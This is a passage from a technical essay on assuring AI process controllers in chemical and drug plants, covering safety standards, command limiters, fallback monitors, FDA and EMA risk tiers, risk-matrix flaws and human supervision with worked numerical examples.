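The AI controller in the worked example belongs at level C because its errors determine how often the shutdown system has to act, and TR 5469 gives a change in this demand rate as an example of that level. On this reading, an owner with good safeguards still has to provide some assurance of the controller itself. The owner could limit the controller's outputs so firmly that it cannot cause extra demands on the shutdown system, which would arguably move it to level D. That would offer a way to use the adaptive models that draft Annex 22 excludes from critical drug production, but only where such limits can prevent the relevant harm.

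The line between classes II and III is also uncertain. In *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, a comment on TR 5469, Ladkin (2024) calls it an open question how engineers can verify and validate machine-learning subsystems in safety-critical applications. Until they have an answer, two assessors could put the same network in different classes.

ISO and IEC are developing a successor to TR 5469, called TS 22440, which will set requirements rather than only provide information. The first part, registered as a project in May 2024, covers AI inside safety functions. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, it also covers the use of conventional safety functions to protect a system that uses AI. The third part gives examples, and ISO/IEC records that the comment and voting period on its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026.

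IEC is also revising IEC 61508. The draft scope that BSI, the British standards body, published for comment covers class I software, and class II software in combination with TS 22440. For class III, it says only that safety integrity levels can apply to the hardware that runs the software. IEC registered the final text of the hardware part for formal approval on 29 May 2026, and the 61508 Association expects the new edition in early 2027 (*Standards Development*). If TS 22440 comes out after the new edition, manufacturers will have a standard that allows class II technology but refers to requirements that have not yet been published.

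### Limits on the controller's commands

A shutdown keeps people safe but stops production, so owners also try to keep the AI from triggering one. Physical limits are the most reliable way to do this. IEC 61508 ranks inherently safe design above protective devices. An owner could, for example, fit a smaller pump or a valve with a mechanical stop that no software can override.

Software can also restrict the AI's commands. For the vessel, it might keep the outlet valve between 20% and 80% open and limit its movement to 2 percentage points a minute. If the AI ordered the valve to shut from 50%, the valve would take 15 minutes to reach 20% and stop there. Operators and slower safeguards would have those 15 minutes to react.

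TR 5469 calls this arrangement a safety cage and describes two weaknesses. Limits that are too tight can make the AI behave much like the limiter, so the plant gains nothing from using AI. Fixed limits also work poorly for processes with delayed responses, because the same command may be harmless at one moment and dangerous ten minutes later. Opening a cooling valve to 30% may be enough at the start of a reaction but far too little once it speeds up.

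A more sophisticated limiter takes the state of the process into account. Suppose a reactor must stay below 150 °C, and let h = 150 − T be the distance between its temperature T and that limit. The limiter allows only commands for which

dh/dt ≥ −αh,

so the temperature may rise by at most α(150 − T) a minute. With α = 0.1 per minute, the reactor can warm by 2 °C a minute at 130 °C but by only 0.2 °C a minute at 148 °C. If the rule always holds, a reactor that starts below the limit never crosses it. Control engineers call h a barrier function. The weakness is that the limiter has to predict how each command will affect the temperature. If its model underestimates the heat from the reaction, the guarantee fails, so the reactor still needs an independent shutdown system.

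In layer of protection analysis, Lundteigen gives a control system no credit for stopping an event that began in that same system. A limiter on the AI's own control computer may prevent most excursions, but the owner can't count it as a separate layer. To count it, the owner would have to install it on independent equipment and show how reliably it works.

Limits are also useful while a controller learns. TR 5469 warns that it is dangerous for a reinforcement learning algorithm to make random trials while connected to a hazardous process. Training in a simulation avoids that danger, but when the controller starts work in the real plant it still needs limits, such as the expert-certified range in the operating-recipe design described earlier.

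If a limiter corrects every dangerous command during training without lowering the algorithm's score, the algorithm may not learn to avoid such commands. The controller may then run against its limits constantly and depend on the limiter to work every time. Designers can discourage this by penalizing each correction.

### Handing over to a simpler controller

A monitor can take control away from the AI altogether instead of correcting individual commands. In the Simplex design, a plant has an AI controller for normal operation and a simpler fallback controller whose behaviour engineers understand well. The monitor lets the AI act as long as the fallback could still bring the process back to safety, and switches to the fallback before that stops being true. The AI can be as complicated as its designers like, because the proof of safety depends on the monitor and the fallback.

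The fallback controller has to take over before the reactor reaches its temperature limit. Suppose the reactor is warming by 4 °C a minute and the fallback, with full cooling, needs three minutes to stop the rise. If the rate falls steadily to zero, the temperature climbs another 6 °C, so the fallback must take over by 144 °C to stay within the 150 °C limit. If the monitor checks only once a minute, it must trigger the handover at 140 °C, because the reactor could warm by another 4 °C before the next check. The AI therefore can't use the last 10 °C of the safe range when the temperature is rising this fast, even if running there would be more efficient.

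The monitor may look for inputs unlike the training data or for commands outside a known safe region. It can also use the network's confidence, but TR 5469 cautions that this needs careful calibration because classifiers often give wrong answers with high confidence. The monitor may itself be an AI model if its designers can justify how independent it is of the AI it checks. Using different training data, development teams, hardware and sensors for the two makes them less likely to fail in the same way.

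*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes a similar arrangement for cars, in which a verifiable monitor detects failures in an AI component and triggers a move to a safe state. The monitor serves as the safety mechanism under ISO 26262, the car industry's functional-safety standard. A car can usually reach a safe state by slowing to a stop, but switching off the power, one of the fallbacks TR 5469 lists, could be disastrous for a reactor that needs its cooling pumps.

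Some plants may revert to manual control instead, one of the fallbacks that CISA and its partners list for AI that crosses a performance or safety threshold. This suits slow processes, such as a cell culture that staff can feed by hand, much better than a reactor where they have three minutes to act. People can also make matters worse by taking over. In an example from TR 5469, a driver takes control of an automated car because it seems too cautious, unaware of black ice on the road. An operator could similarly raise a feed rate that the AI had correctly reduced.

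### Harms that no protection layer detects

Protection layers act on quantities that engineers can measure and set limits for. A feeding controller with a small, constant error might change the composition of a protein drug without ever producing an unsafe pressure or temperature. The bioreactor's shutdown systems would not activate, and the drug could harm a patient months later.

Wear and emissions can build up in the same way. A controller that adjusts a valve every five seconds may hold the flow very steady while wearing out the valve. A burner with slightly too little air could release extra carbon monoxide for months without reaching the level that shuts it down. Some protection layers also prevent one harm by causing a smaller one. For example, a relief valve that vents to the air instead of a flare may protect the vessel but pollute the surroundings.

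Safety engineers can reply that such harms usually develop slowly, which leaves time to test the product, inspect the valve or measure the emissions. Where an instrument can detect the harm, the owner can add a protection layer, such as a carbon monoxide analyser that shuts the burner down. This reply works well for emissions and wear but less well for drug quality, because some important properties take days to measure and a small bias can go unnoticed. For a drug plant, independent limits are useful alongside the regulators' tests of the model but can't replace them.

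### Faults that defeat several layers

The worked example multiplied the failure probabilities of the layers, which is valid only if they fail independently. Suppose the controller and the shutdown system share a pressure sensor, and once in 100 years it sticks at a low reading. The controller closes the outlet to raise the pressure, and the shutdown system does nothing because the reading stays low. Only the relief valve is left, and it fails 1 time in 100, so this fault alone causes an explosion 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 times a year, ten times the tolerable rate. A better shutdown computer would not lower that rate, because it would receive the same false reading.

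An AI controller and its safeguards can share points of failure that are easy to miss. If the controller and the shutdown system use the same valve, wear from constant adjustment may stop the valve from closing in an emergency. An AI monitor trained on the same data as the controller may have the same blind spots. The controller and its safeguards may also depend on one power supply or network connection.

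Engineers have long dealt with shared faults, usually by separating the equipment and varying its design. The relief valve in the example still works despite the sensor fault because it is mechanical and responds directly to pressure. An owner could also give the shutdown system its own valve and its own sensor of a different type. These measures cost money but require no knowledge of how the AI works, so the objection applies more to poorly designed plants than to the approach itself.

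A learned controller could still cause problems that engineers did not foresee. It might combine an unusual temperature with an unusual feed rate, each within its own limit, and start a reaction too fast for the relief valve to handle. A HAZOP team can consider combinations, but it can't examine all of them. Limiting which combinations of values are allowed is safer than limiting each variable separately, though it also rules out some conditions in which an AI might improve performance.

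### More excursions than expected

The owner has to estimate the controller's excursion rate before the plant has much experience with it, and drift or retraining can change the rate later. If the owner assumes 0.05 excursions a year and the true rate is 0.5, a shutdown system that fails on 2% of demands leaves the explosion rate ten times too high, at one every 10,000 years.

The owner has a good chance of discovering the mistake before an explosion, because the shutdown system can record every demand. At the assumed rate, the chance of two or more demands in the first year is about 1 in 800, so a second demand in that year would be strong evidence that the assumption was wrong. At a true rate of 0.5 a year, the owner should expect two demands within about four years. The owner could then remove the AI from control while an explosion was still very unlikely.

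Testing the shutdown system more often can also compensate for some extra demands. If a simple system develops dangerous hidden failures at a rate of λ per year and is tested every T years, its average probability of failure on demand is about λT/2. With λ = 0.04, annual tests give 2%, and tests about every five weeks give 0.2%. But Lundteigen points out that more frequent testing does not make the equipment more reliable. It also doesn't turn a SIL 1 design into a SIL 2 design, because SIL 2 has stricter hardware and software requirements.

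If the controller caused five excursions a year, the owner would have to use the other measure in the SIL table, dangerous failures per hour, because an excursion would soon follow any failure of the shutdown system. With the same relief valve and tolerable rate, the shutdown system could fail dangerously only once in 1,000 years, or about 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ times an hour, which is at the strict end of SIL 2. Frequent shutdowns would also reduce production and might tempt staff to disable the system.

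The calculation also assumes that excursions are no more likely when the safeguards are weak. They may be more likely during maintenance, for instance, when the process is in an unfamiliar state and part of the shutdown system is out of service. Functional-safety practice already requires compensating measures while a safety function is unavailable. For a plant with an AI controller, an obvious measure is to return to conventional control until the shutdown system is working again.

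## How to rate a controller whose actions nobody reviews

A shutdown system can keep a tank from bursting, but it does not react when a pump feeds the cells slightly too much sugar. A drug plant therefore still has to rate the controller itself and decide whether acting without review is enough to put it in the top tier.

FDA, EMA and ICH have no rule that puts a controller in the top risk tier just because nobody reviews its actions. The argument for such a rule is that when a pump starts on a model's output and nobody looks first, no other evidence has contributed to the decision, so the model's influence, as FDA uses the term, is as high as it can be. But the rule would also require top-tier proof for a controller that can only trim a feed rate by 1%, and conventional controllers have made such adjustments unreviewed for decades. EMA does separate models that describe a process or predict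 its course from "prescriptive" ones that adjust it in real time, but it does not tie this distinction to a risk tier, and none of its examples of low, medium and high risk is clearly a feedback controller.

### Turning an action into a question

FDA's two ratings, influence and consequence, both refer to a question that the model helps answer, such as whether a vial is full enough. A controller acts instead of answering a question, so an assessor has to choose a question for it, and that choice largely determines the rating.

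If the question is how much glucose the pump should add in the next 15 minutes, the controller's influence is high because nothing else informs the dose. The consequence of an error is low, because one bad dose barely changes the culture and the next reading can correct it. If the question is whether the finished batch is fit for release, the consequence is high, but the controller's influence is low if a laboratory tests the batch. Both questions may lead to a rating of medium risk, but the first leads the manufacturer to prove that single doses are accurate, and the second to rely on the batch test. Neither approach deals with a controller that gets hundreds of doses wrong in the same direction.

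A better question is whether the controller's actions over a whole run keep the culture in the range where the plant has shown the product to be acceptable. Influence is then how far the controller can move the process before independent evidence leads someone to correct it. A laboratory result that arrives after a dose can improve only later doses. Consequence is the harm that follows if the process leaves the range and stays outside it. This reading goes beyond FDA's draft, because the models in its two examples sort vials and trial participants, and neither runs equipment.

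### One feed controller in four versions

A hypothetical controller sets the glucose feed for cells that make a protein drug. It acts every 15 minutes, or 96 times a day and 1,344 times in a 14-day run, while the laboratory measures glucose once a day. The target is 5 grams per litre. The cells consume 2.4 grams per litre a day, so each dose should be about 0.025 grams per litre, and the pump can deliver up to 0.1 per dose.

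Glucose affects glycation, the attachment of sugar to the protein, and glycation is a critical quality attribute for this drug. Evidence for the link comes from a Raman-based feedback loop, cited by O’Connor and colleagues, that improved the glycation profile of a cell line in development and raised its output by 25%.

The plant could use the controller in four ways. In all but the last, a laboratory measures glycation in every batch before release.

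| Version | What the controller may do | Likely tier under FDA, ICH and EMA | NRC autonomy level | Most excess glucose in a day, in grams per litre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advises | Proposes each dose to a technician | Medium | 2 | None unless the technician agrees |
| Acts within limits | Changes a scheduled dose by at most 20% | Medium | 3 or 4 | 0.48 |
| Acts freely | Gives any dose the pump can deliver | Medium | 3 or 4 | 7.2 |
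| Acts and releases | Gives any dose, and its own prediction of glycation replaces the laboratory test | High | 3 or 4 | 7.2 |

The drug regulators' tiers follow from their examples. Under FDA's draft, all four versions have high consequence because glycation is critical. The first three have low influence because of the batch test, so they are medium risk, like the vial camera. EMA's examples lead to the same tiers because only the fourth version supports release with reduced testing.

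Closing the loop does not by itself change the drug regulators' tier, which rises only when the plant drops the laboratory test. If a drug plant borrowed the NRC's levels, its level would rise only when the technician stopped approving doses. Removing the limits changes neither rating, although it makes the largest possible error 15 times as big. The AI Act would probably class none of these versions as high-risk, and draft Annex 22 would require the same tests for every version that acts, provided the plant regards feeding as critical.

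The advisory version deserves less credit than it seems to. With one laboratory result a day, the technician has fresh independent evidence for about one proposal in 96. For the rest, the technician has little information about the glucose level beyond what the model already has, and can mainly catch proposals that look absurd.

The version with limits is closest to something FDA has addressed directly. FDA's *Considerations for Complying With 21 CFR 211.110* (2025), a draft on controls and tests during production, covers minor adjustments to equipment and processes. These typically need no extra approval from the quality unit if they stay within justified, preset limits, the unit has approved those limits in the master production record and control strategy, and it reviews the production data before accepting or rejecting the batch. This rule is workable for a closed loop because people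 approve the range and the machine sets each dose. It would apply to the feed controller only by analogy, because the draft excludes the manufacture of active ingredients and the cells are making one.

Someone also has to justify the 20% limit. EMA would probably rate a model that helped to choose it as medium risk, even if the model never ran in production. EFPIA objects that models used only for process design generally fall in ICH's low class. EMA's caution seems right for this controller, because the case for leaving the doses unreviewed depends on the limit.

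### Where to count the batch test

Under FDA's draft, a check on the model lowers only its influence rating, but O'Connor and colleagues also let such checks lower the consequence rating, as in their bioreactor case. The tier for the version of the feed controller that acts freely depends on which practice the assessor follows.

| Where the assessor counts the batch test | Influence | Consequence | Model risk |
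|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | High | High | High |
| Under influence, as FDA does | Low | High | Medium |
| Under consequence | High | Low | Probably medium |
| Under both | Low | Low | Low |

The plant, the controller and the test are the same in every row. Counting the test twice moves the controller from the top tier to the bottom tier, where EMA does not ask for validation data on the model.

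FDA's placement works well for the vials, since measuring a sample of them is evidence on whether they are full. It fits a controller less well. The result of a glycation test two weeks later can't help anyone decide how much glucose to add today, so it isn't really evidence on the feeding decision. The test does make it less likely that a feeding error harms a patient, and FDA asks manufacturers to consider the probability of harm when they rate consequence. The plant would also run the test if a technician fed the cells by hand, so the test doesn't depend on how the plant uses the model. An assessor could therefore defend either of the middle rows, but not the last, which counts the same reduction in risk twice.

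O'Connor and colleagues note that the rating may shift if critical quality attributes are sensitive to the course of the process. Glycation is sensitive to glucose, which makes a low consequence rating hard to justify here.

EMA's two-stage assessment offers some protection against double counting, because an inspector can compare the two ratings and see how much of the reduction comes from the batch test. ISPE (2024) asked EMA to drop the first stage, which rates the model in isolation, arguing that risk depends entirely on the context of use. ISPE is right that software has no risk rating until someone gives it a job, but an assessor can rate it for a specific job without counting the checks. For the feed controller, that rating is in the first row of the table, and it is the risk the plant would face if it stopped testing batches.

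### What a batch test does not protect

Testing the finished batch can replace some of the protection that review gives patients. The test is fairly strong here because one sample from a well-mixed tank represents the whole tank. Testing 50 vials, by comparison, may miss a fault that affects one vial in 100.

Laboratory testing protects the plant much less than it protects patients. Suppose one action in 10,000 starts a fault that spoils the batch, for example because the glucose estimate sticks at a low value. That is an excellent record for a single action, but over the 1,344 actions in a batch, the chance of at least one such fault is 1 − 0.9999¹³⁴⁴, or about 12.6%, so the plant loses roughly one batch in eight. If the laboratory detects 99% of spoiled batches, about one batch in 800 still reaches patients with the fault. A technician who noticed the stuck estimate on the third day might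 have saved the batch, whereas the laboratory can only reject it. If the drug is scarce, patients may then have to wait for the next batch.

A product test doesn't protect equipment or workers. If the pump overfills the tank, foam can block the exhaust filter and raise the pressure long before anyone measures glycation. FDA's ratings concern the safety, effectiveness and quality of drugs, so they don't obviously cover a damaged vessel or an injured operator. A plant has to assess those harms separately, using the protection layers that safety engineers design. A tier lowered because of final product testing would be worthless at a solvent plant, where a bad product may harm nobody but a hot reactor could kill the operator.

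### Speed, reversibility and small errors

Whether a check can replace review depends a good deal on how fast the process can change. Suppose product quality is acceptable while glucose stays between 4 and 6 grams per litre, and the scheduled dose matches what the cells consume. With the 20% limit, a controller that errs as far as it can in one direction needs about two days to leave that range, so the laboratory can detect the drift in at least one daily sample before then. Without the limit, the controller can push glucose above 6 grams per litre in 14 doses, or three and a half hours, so a daily sample would rarely catch the error in time.

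A controller belongs in a higher tier if it can take the process out of its acceptable range before independent evidence reaches someone who can correct it. This is a better criterion than whether the controller acts without human approval. The plant could lower the freely acting controller's tier by fitting a smaller pump or by measuring glucose every two hours with a separate instrument. Adding a technician who approves every proposal would not lower the tier.

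Overfeeding is also harder for staff to undo than underfeeding. If the controller stops feeding, glucose takes about 50 hours to run out, and a technician who notices the decline can add more. If the controller feeds at the pump's maximum rate for a day, glucose reaches about 12 grams per litre. Staff cannot remove the excess, so they have to keep the pump off for three days while the cells consume it. A plant could reasonably set a tighter upper limit than lower limit, although a two-axis rating gives it no particular reason to.

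Small errors matter when they are all in the same direction. If each dose is off by 0.001 grams per litre at random, the errors mostly cancel, leaving a total of about 0.04 over the run, because the total of independent errors grows with the square root of their number. If every dose is too large by that amount, the total is 1.3. Feedback normally prevents this, because the controller measures the rising glucose and cuts the next dose. But feedback cannot correct an error in the measurement itself. If the model reads 1 gram per litre too low, the controller will hold the culture at 6 while the screen shows a steady 5.

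A daily laboratory sample would reveal a bias that large almost at once, but a smaller one takes longer. If the difference between model and laboratory normally varies by 0.4 grams per litre, the average of n daily differences varies by 0.4/√n. It takes about seven samples, or half the run, before a bias of 0.3 is twice that variation. FDA notes that some risk-management tools take account of how easily people can detect a harm, but its matrix has no separate rating for this.

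Plants also have good reasons to take fewer laboratory samples. *In-line Raman spectroscopy real-time glucose prediction method* (Thomas, Marks and colleagues, 2026) describes how Merck developed and validated a Raman measurement to replace the laboratory glucose assay in commercial fermentation for a pneumococcal vaccine. The laboratory assay takes time and money, and it can expose staff to dangerous bacteria, so replacing it may well make them safer. But if a plant then let the Raman measurement drive a feed pump, it would have removed the evidence most likely to show that the measurement had drifted. The controller's influence would be higher even though nobody had changed the controller.

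### Whether a model can detect its own failed assumptions

FDA's 2025 draft on in-process controls has caused an open dispute about this problem. The underlying regulation, 21 CFR 211.110, requires manufacturers to test materials during production as appropriate, and requires the quality unit to approve or reject them. The draft gives plants considerable freedom in how they test, such as measuring material on the line without removing a sample, or using a related quantity like a dryer's outlet temperature in place of moisture. But FDA concludes that a control strategy that relies only on current process models would not satisfy the regulation.

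The agency knows of no process model whose maker has shown that its assumptions will stay valid in routine production, or that the manufacturer could detect a failed assumption. The agency's example is a model of continuous mixing that assumes the powder mixes evenly. Suppose the feeders deliver 100 grams of drug in every kilogram of powder, so the model predicts a concentration of 10%. If 5 of those grams stick to the mixer's wall, the powder that leaves contains about 9.5%. The model still predicts 10% because it relies on the feeders' weights, which are still correct.

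Industry groups objected strongly to the exclusion. Eglovitch (2025), in *Advanced manufacturing*, reports that PhRMA, the American drug makers' association, said the exclusion contradicted ICH guidance, which credits process models with "superior assurance of product quality". PhRMA and ISPE warned that it could hold back new methods well beyond continuous manufacturing. BIO, the biotechnology association, asked FDA to replace the categorical rule with one based on science and risk.

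Two companies gave more specific answers, according to Pharmaceutical Technology's *Stakeholders React to FDA's Push for Quality, Integrity, and Uniformity* (2025). The software company Aspen Technology argued that statistical measures can show when an assumption no longer holds and trigger a physical test. Bristol Myers Squibb thought it could be difficult to prove a model's validity through constant monitoring, and instead proposed a plan for verifying the assumptions, supported by an instrument that measures tablets.

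Aspen's answer works for faults that change the model's inputs, such as a sudden shift in powder density, which could produce readings far from the training data. It fails in FDA's own example, where every input looks normal. Bristol Myers Squibb's proposal is stronger, but it works because it adds an independent measurement, which largely supports FDA's point. The remaining dispute is over how often the plant has to make that measurement.

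The industry groups have a better case against the draft's wording. FDA accepts models paired with "process monitoring (including process inputs and outputs)". A manufacturer whose mixing model uses feeder weights is already monitoring inputs and could argue that it complies, although the powder on the wall would not show up in those weights. The draft would be clearer if it required a measurement that changes when the model's assumption fails. The exclusion is also less absolute than its critics suggest, since it covers "current" models and FDA invites companies to discuss alternatives. FDA lists the document as a draft that is not for implementation.

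A review by FDA officials found process models in at least 15 approved drug applications from eight companies between 2012 and 2025 (Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA review details use of manufacturing process models in drug applications*). One covered Raman measurement and feeding control in the production of a biosimilar antibody, which is close to the hypothetical feed controller. Ajaz Hussain, a former FDA official, said the total was progress but "still an outlier".

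FDA's doubt applies more strongly to a controller than to a mixing model, because a wrong prediction about powder doesn't change the powder, but a controller acting on a wrong glucose estimate changes the culture. The screen then shows a flat line, so the change isn't visible. In the fourth version, the plant would also release the batch based on a prediction that may depend on the same estimate. That version belongs in the top tier under any of the drug regulators' schemes, and a manufacturer would need some independent measurement of the product to justify it convincingly.

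### Wrong rankings in a risk matrix

FDA combines its two ratings in a matrix, and risk analysts were criticising such matrices well before anyone applied them to AI. In the best-known critique, Cox (2008) showed that a matrix can rank a smaller risk above a larger one. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) retells one of Cox's examples, in which one leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour and another spills 10 pounds once a week. Under a US military standard, both arguably get the highest frequency rating. The first leak is rated medium risk because its severity counts as negligible, while the second is rated high. Yet the first spills 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the second.

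A controller that makes a slight error 96 times a day is like the small leak. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, quote a related warning from an international standard on risk assessment that users of a matrix cannot add risks together, so no number of low risks amounts to a medium one. An assessor who rated each dose separately could not combine 1,344 low ratings into a rating for the whole run.

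Cox found that risk matrices do worst when their two axes are negatively correlated, so that frequent events tend to be mild and severe ones rare. He showed that they can then do worse than random guessing. Influence and consequence are probably negatively correlated too, because manufacturers add the most independent checks where an error would do the most harm. As an example, influence could be the chance that a wrong output escapes correction, with anything below 50% counted as low. Consequence could count as low below $1 million.

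| Controller | Chance that an error escapes | Loss if it does | Rating | Expected loss per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45% (low) | $900,000 (low) | Low | $405,000 |
| B | 5% (low) | $2 million (high) | Medium | $100,000 |

Controller B gets the higher tier and the heavier burden of proof, although an error by controller A costs four times as much on average.

How often this happens in practice is less clear. Vatanpour and colleagues tested Cox's argument on twelve infections that blood transfusions can transmit, using Canadian data from 1987 to 1996. Frequency and severity were strongly negatively correlated (−0.81), yet the matrix ranked the medium risks above the low ones, although the low category contained risks that differed a thousandfold. Wrong rankings appeared only after the researchers added hypothetical infections that fitted the trend in the data. They concluded that a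 matrix should inform decisions but not determine them.

Krisper goes further, listing 24 problems with risk matrices and recommending fully quantitative methods instead. Those methods are hard to apply to a new learned controller because nobody knows its error rate until the plant has run it for some time. FDA's matrix also has a more modest purpose than most. It determines how much evidence a manufacturer should supply to establish the model's reliability, so a wrong ranking leads first to too much or too little testing.

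The plant can calculate how far the feed controller could push the culture unchecked without knowing the controller's error rate. It needs only the pump's maximum dose, the cells' consumption and the time between laboratory samples, all of which it knows before the first run.

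## Whether a supervisor can notice a fault and intervene in time

That calculation assumes someone reads the laboratory result and corrects the feed. Many tiers depend on a similar assumption. Article 14 of the AI Act and level 3 of the NRC's scale, for example, both let a machine act without review of each action as long as a person supervises it. The supervisor is then a safeguard, like a relief valve, and the owner needs to know how often it fails.

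### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) makes the best-known argument against relying on supervisors. It points out that designers automate the tasks they understand and leave operators with the rest. In a process plant, this often means that operators take over only when something has gone wrong. They then need more skill than in normal running, but they have had less practice.

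An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly with a few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and makes it oscillate. This skill fades without use, so someone who has watched an automatic controller for years may handle the process like a beginner. They may then be unable to tell whether an oscillation comes from the fault or from their own attempts to correct it. Operators also need to know what the process has been doing. Bainbridge notes that operators of manually controlled plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for the process. A supervisor responding to an alarm doesn't have that time.

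Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people can't keep their visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Alarms therefore have to detect most faults, and someone has to notice if the alarms fail. Requiring operators to keep a log may not help, because people can copy down readings without thinking about them.

Even an attentive operator may be unable to judge an automatic controller's decisions. Plants install these controllers partly because they decide better or faster than people, so the operator can check only whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge argues that if the operator has to check the decisions themselves, the computer must use methods and a pace that a person can follow, even if these are less efficient. This favours designs in which machine learning only tunes a conventional controller.

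Automatic control can also hide a developing fault. Suppose deposits build up in a reactor's cooling system and the controller gradually opens the cooling valve from 40% to 100% to compensate. The temperature stays level until the valve is fully open, so when it starts to rise, the operator has no extra cooling to apply. An alarm on the valve's position would have given a much earlier warning.

### Performance after the automation fails

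Researchers have since tested parts of Bainbridge's argument. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues summarise their 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, which compared systems by degree of automation, meaning how much of the work the machine does, from gathering information to carrying out an action. A higher degree improved performance while the automation worked (average rank correlation +0.51) but worsened it when the automation broke down and people had to take over (−0.34). The researchers call this the lumberjack effect, by analogy with taller trees falling harder.

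Performance after a breakdown seemed to suffer most when systems went from analysing information to choosing actions. The correlation between that step and performance was −0.90, although it came from only two experiments. If the result holds, a screen that proposes glucose doses already carries much of the risk, even though a technician approves each dose. Rank correlations show only the direction of an effect, so a plant can't use them to estimate how often its supervisor would fail. Only three of the 18 experiments used experts.

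*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) found a similar effect in an experiment where 204 students ran a simulated air traffic sector for three half-hour sessions. For half the students, software highlighted aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths. For the other half, it prevented collisions itself by moving one aircraft to a new altitude. Both versions missed six of the 30 conflicts, and students with the highlighting version resolved those six faster. Students resolved fewer of the missed conflicts when they reported a heavier workload or more fatigue than usual.

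The students had good reason to stay alert because their controller failed six times in 90 minutes. No plant would keep a controller that failed that often, and an operator whose controller fails once a year has much less reason to stay alert.

The main contrary evidence comes from a nuclear simulator study, *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020), in which licensed crews carried out realistic procedures with different degrees of automation. With more automation, the crews were more aware of the situation, and their performance after a failure was not measurably worse. In Balfe's *Impact of Automation*, participants doing a complex control task also found the work easier with more automation, even during disruptions, and their performance varied least at the highest level of automation.

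Wickens and colleagues object that the automation in the nuclear study never failed. A valve stuck, but the computerised procedures kept working. They add that each condition had only eight crews, and that the awareness test measured whether operators knew which readings were important, not their values. The first objection is the most relevant to AI controllers. The study suggests that automation can help a crew deal with broken equipment, but the supervisor of a learned controller also has to notice when the automation itself is wrong. Even so, Wickens and colleagues accept that it remains an open question whether the lumberjack effect applies to real plants.

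### Automation bias

People who check a machine's output may still accept errors in it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two forms of automation bias: acting on incorrect advice and overlooking a problem the system failed to flag.

Estimates of how often people follow wrong advice vary widely. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

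At those rates, human review would catch far fewer errors than designers may assume. Of 16 wrong doses proposed by a glucose controller, about 13 would reach the cells if the reviewer did as badly as the inexperienced radiologists, and about nine if the reviewer matched the very experienced ones.

Other experiments found much less bias. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the public followed incorrect AI advice in 9% of trials and West Point cadets in 3.9%. Both groups more often made the opposite mistake of rejecting correct advice. A supervisor who does that could shut down a controller that was working properly.

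In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts assessed tissue samples with AI support. They abandoned a correct judgement for wrong advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, and used good advice to correct a mistake in 29. The 560 include assessments in which the advice was right, so the rate of such errors when the advice was wrong must have been higher. Time pressure didn't make these errors more frequent, but it seemed to make them larger.

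Automation bias may vary between studies partly because their participants differ. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that many of the experiments with clear automation bias used paid online workers who had no stake in the task. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts did work that resembled their own jobs. Plant operators are closer to these experts than to the online workers, although the radiologists were experts too.

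The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra work. Operators who must write a justification each time they override the controller may therefore override it less often, including when an override is necessary.

Most of these experiments showed a person each output and asked for a judgement. The supervisor of a closed loop may never look at the output that goes wrong, so overlooking a fault is probably a greater danger than misjudging one. *What is Human in Judgment?* did not test for overlooked faults.

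### AI advice in a simulated chemical plant

Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) came closer to industrial conditions in *Managing the unexpected*. They recruited 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, to run a simulated formaldehyde plant, and analysed results from 87. The first group had ordinary alarms and paper procedures. The second had prioritised alarms, the third also had on-screen procedures, and the fourth also had an AI system that detected faults early, warned of their consequences and suggested a short recovery procedure.

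In the simplest scenario, a tank's automatic pressure control failed and participants had to adjust the nitrogen supply by hand. In the next, the main nitrogen supply failed and they had to switch to a slow backup. The group with AI advice reacted and recovered faster in both. This suggests a working AI adviser can help a person take over from a failed controller, but the adviser would have to be separate enough from the controller not to fail with it.

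The hardest scenario was a cooling fault that set off a flood of alarms. Only a worker out in the plant could repair it, so participants had to keep the reactor from overheating until the 18-minute mark. AI advice made no clear difference to the outcome, but with only 21 people in each of the two groups, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit. Participants made fewer errors in this scenario when the alarms were prioritised, but the researchers ran about 30 statistical tests for that comparison, so one or two positive results could easily have occurred by chance.

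Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, report on 47 participants in what appears to be the same experiment. They found that AI support reduced workload and increased awareness of the situation, but warn that it could also reduce awareness and encourage over-reliance. Neither paper tested what participants did when the AI's advice was wrong.

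### One fault against the clock

Even a skilled and attentive supervisor needs time to correct a fault. Suppose an AI controller holds a reactor at 130 °C, and the temperature must stay below 150 °C. The controller wrongly cuts the cooling, and an alarm sounds at 138 °C. The operator takes two minutes to respond to the alarm, eight to find the cause and one to apply full cooling by hand. As in the earlier fallback example, the cooling then takes three minutes to stop the temperature rising. In those three minutes, the reactor warms as much as it would in 1.5 minutes at the original rate.

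| | Warming by 0.5 °C a minute | Warming by 4 °C a minute |
|---|---|---|
| Time from fault to alarm | 16 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Time from alarm to 150 °C without action | 24 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Time the response uses up, counting the cooling delay as 1.5 minutes | 12.5 minutes | 12.5 minutes |
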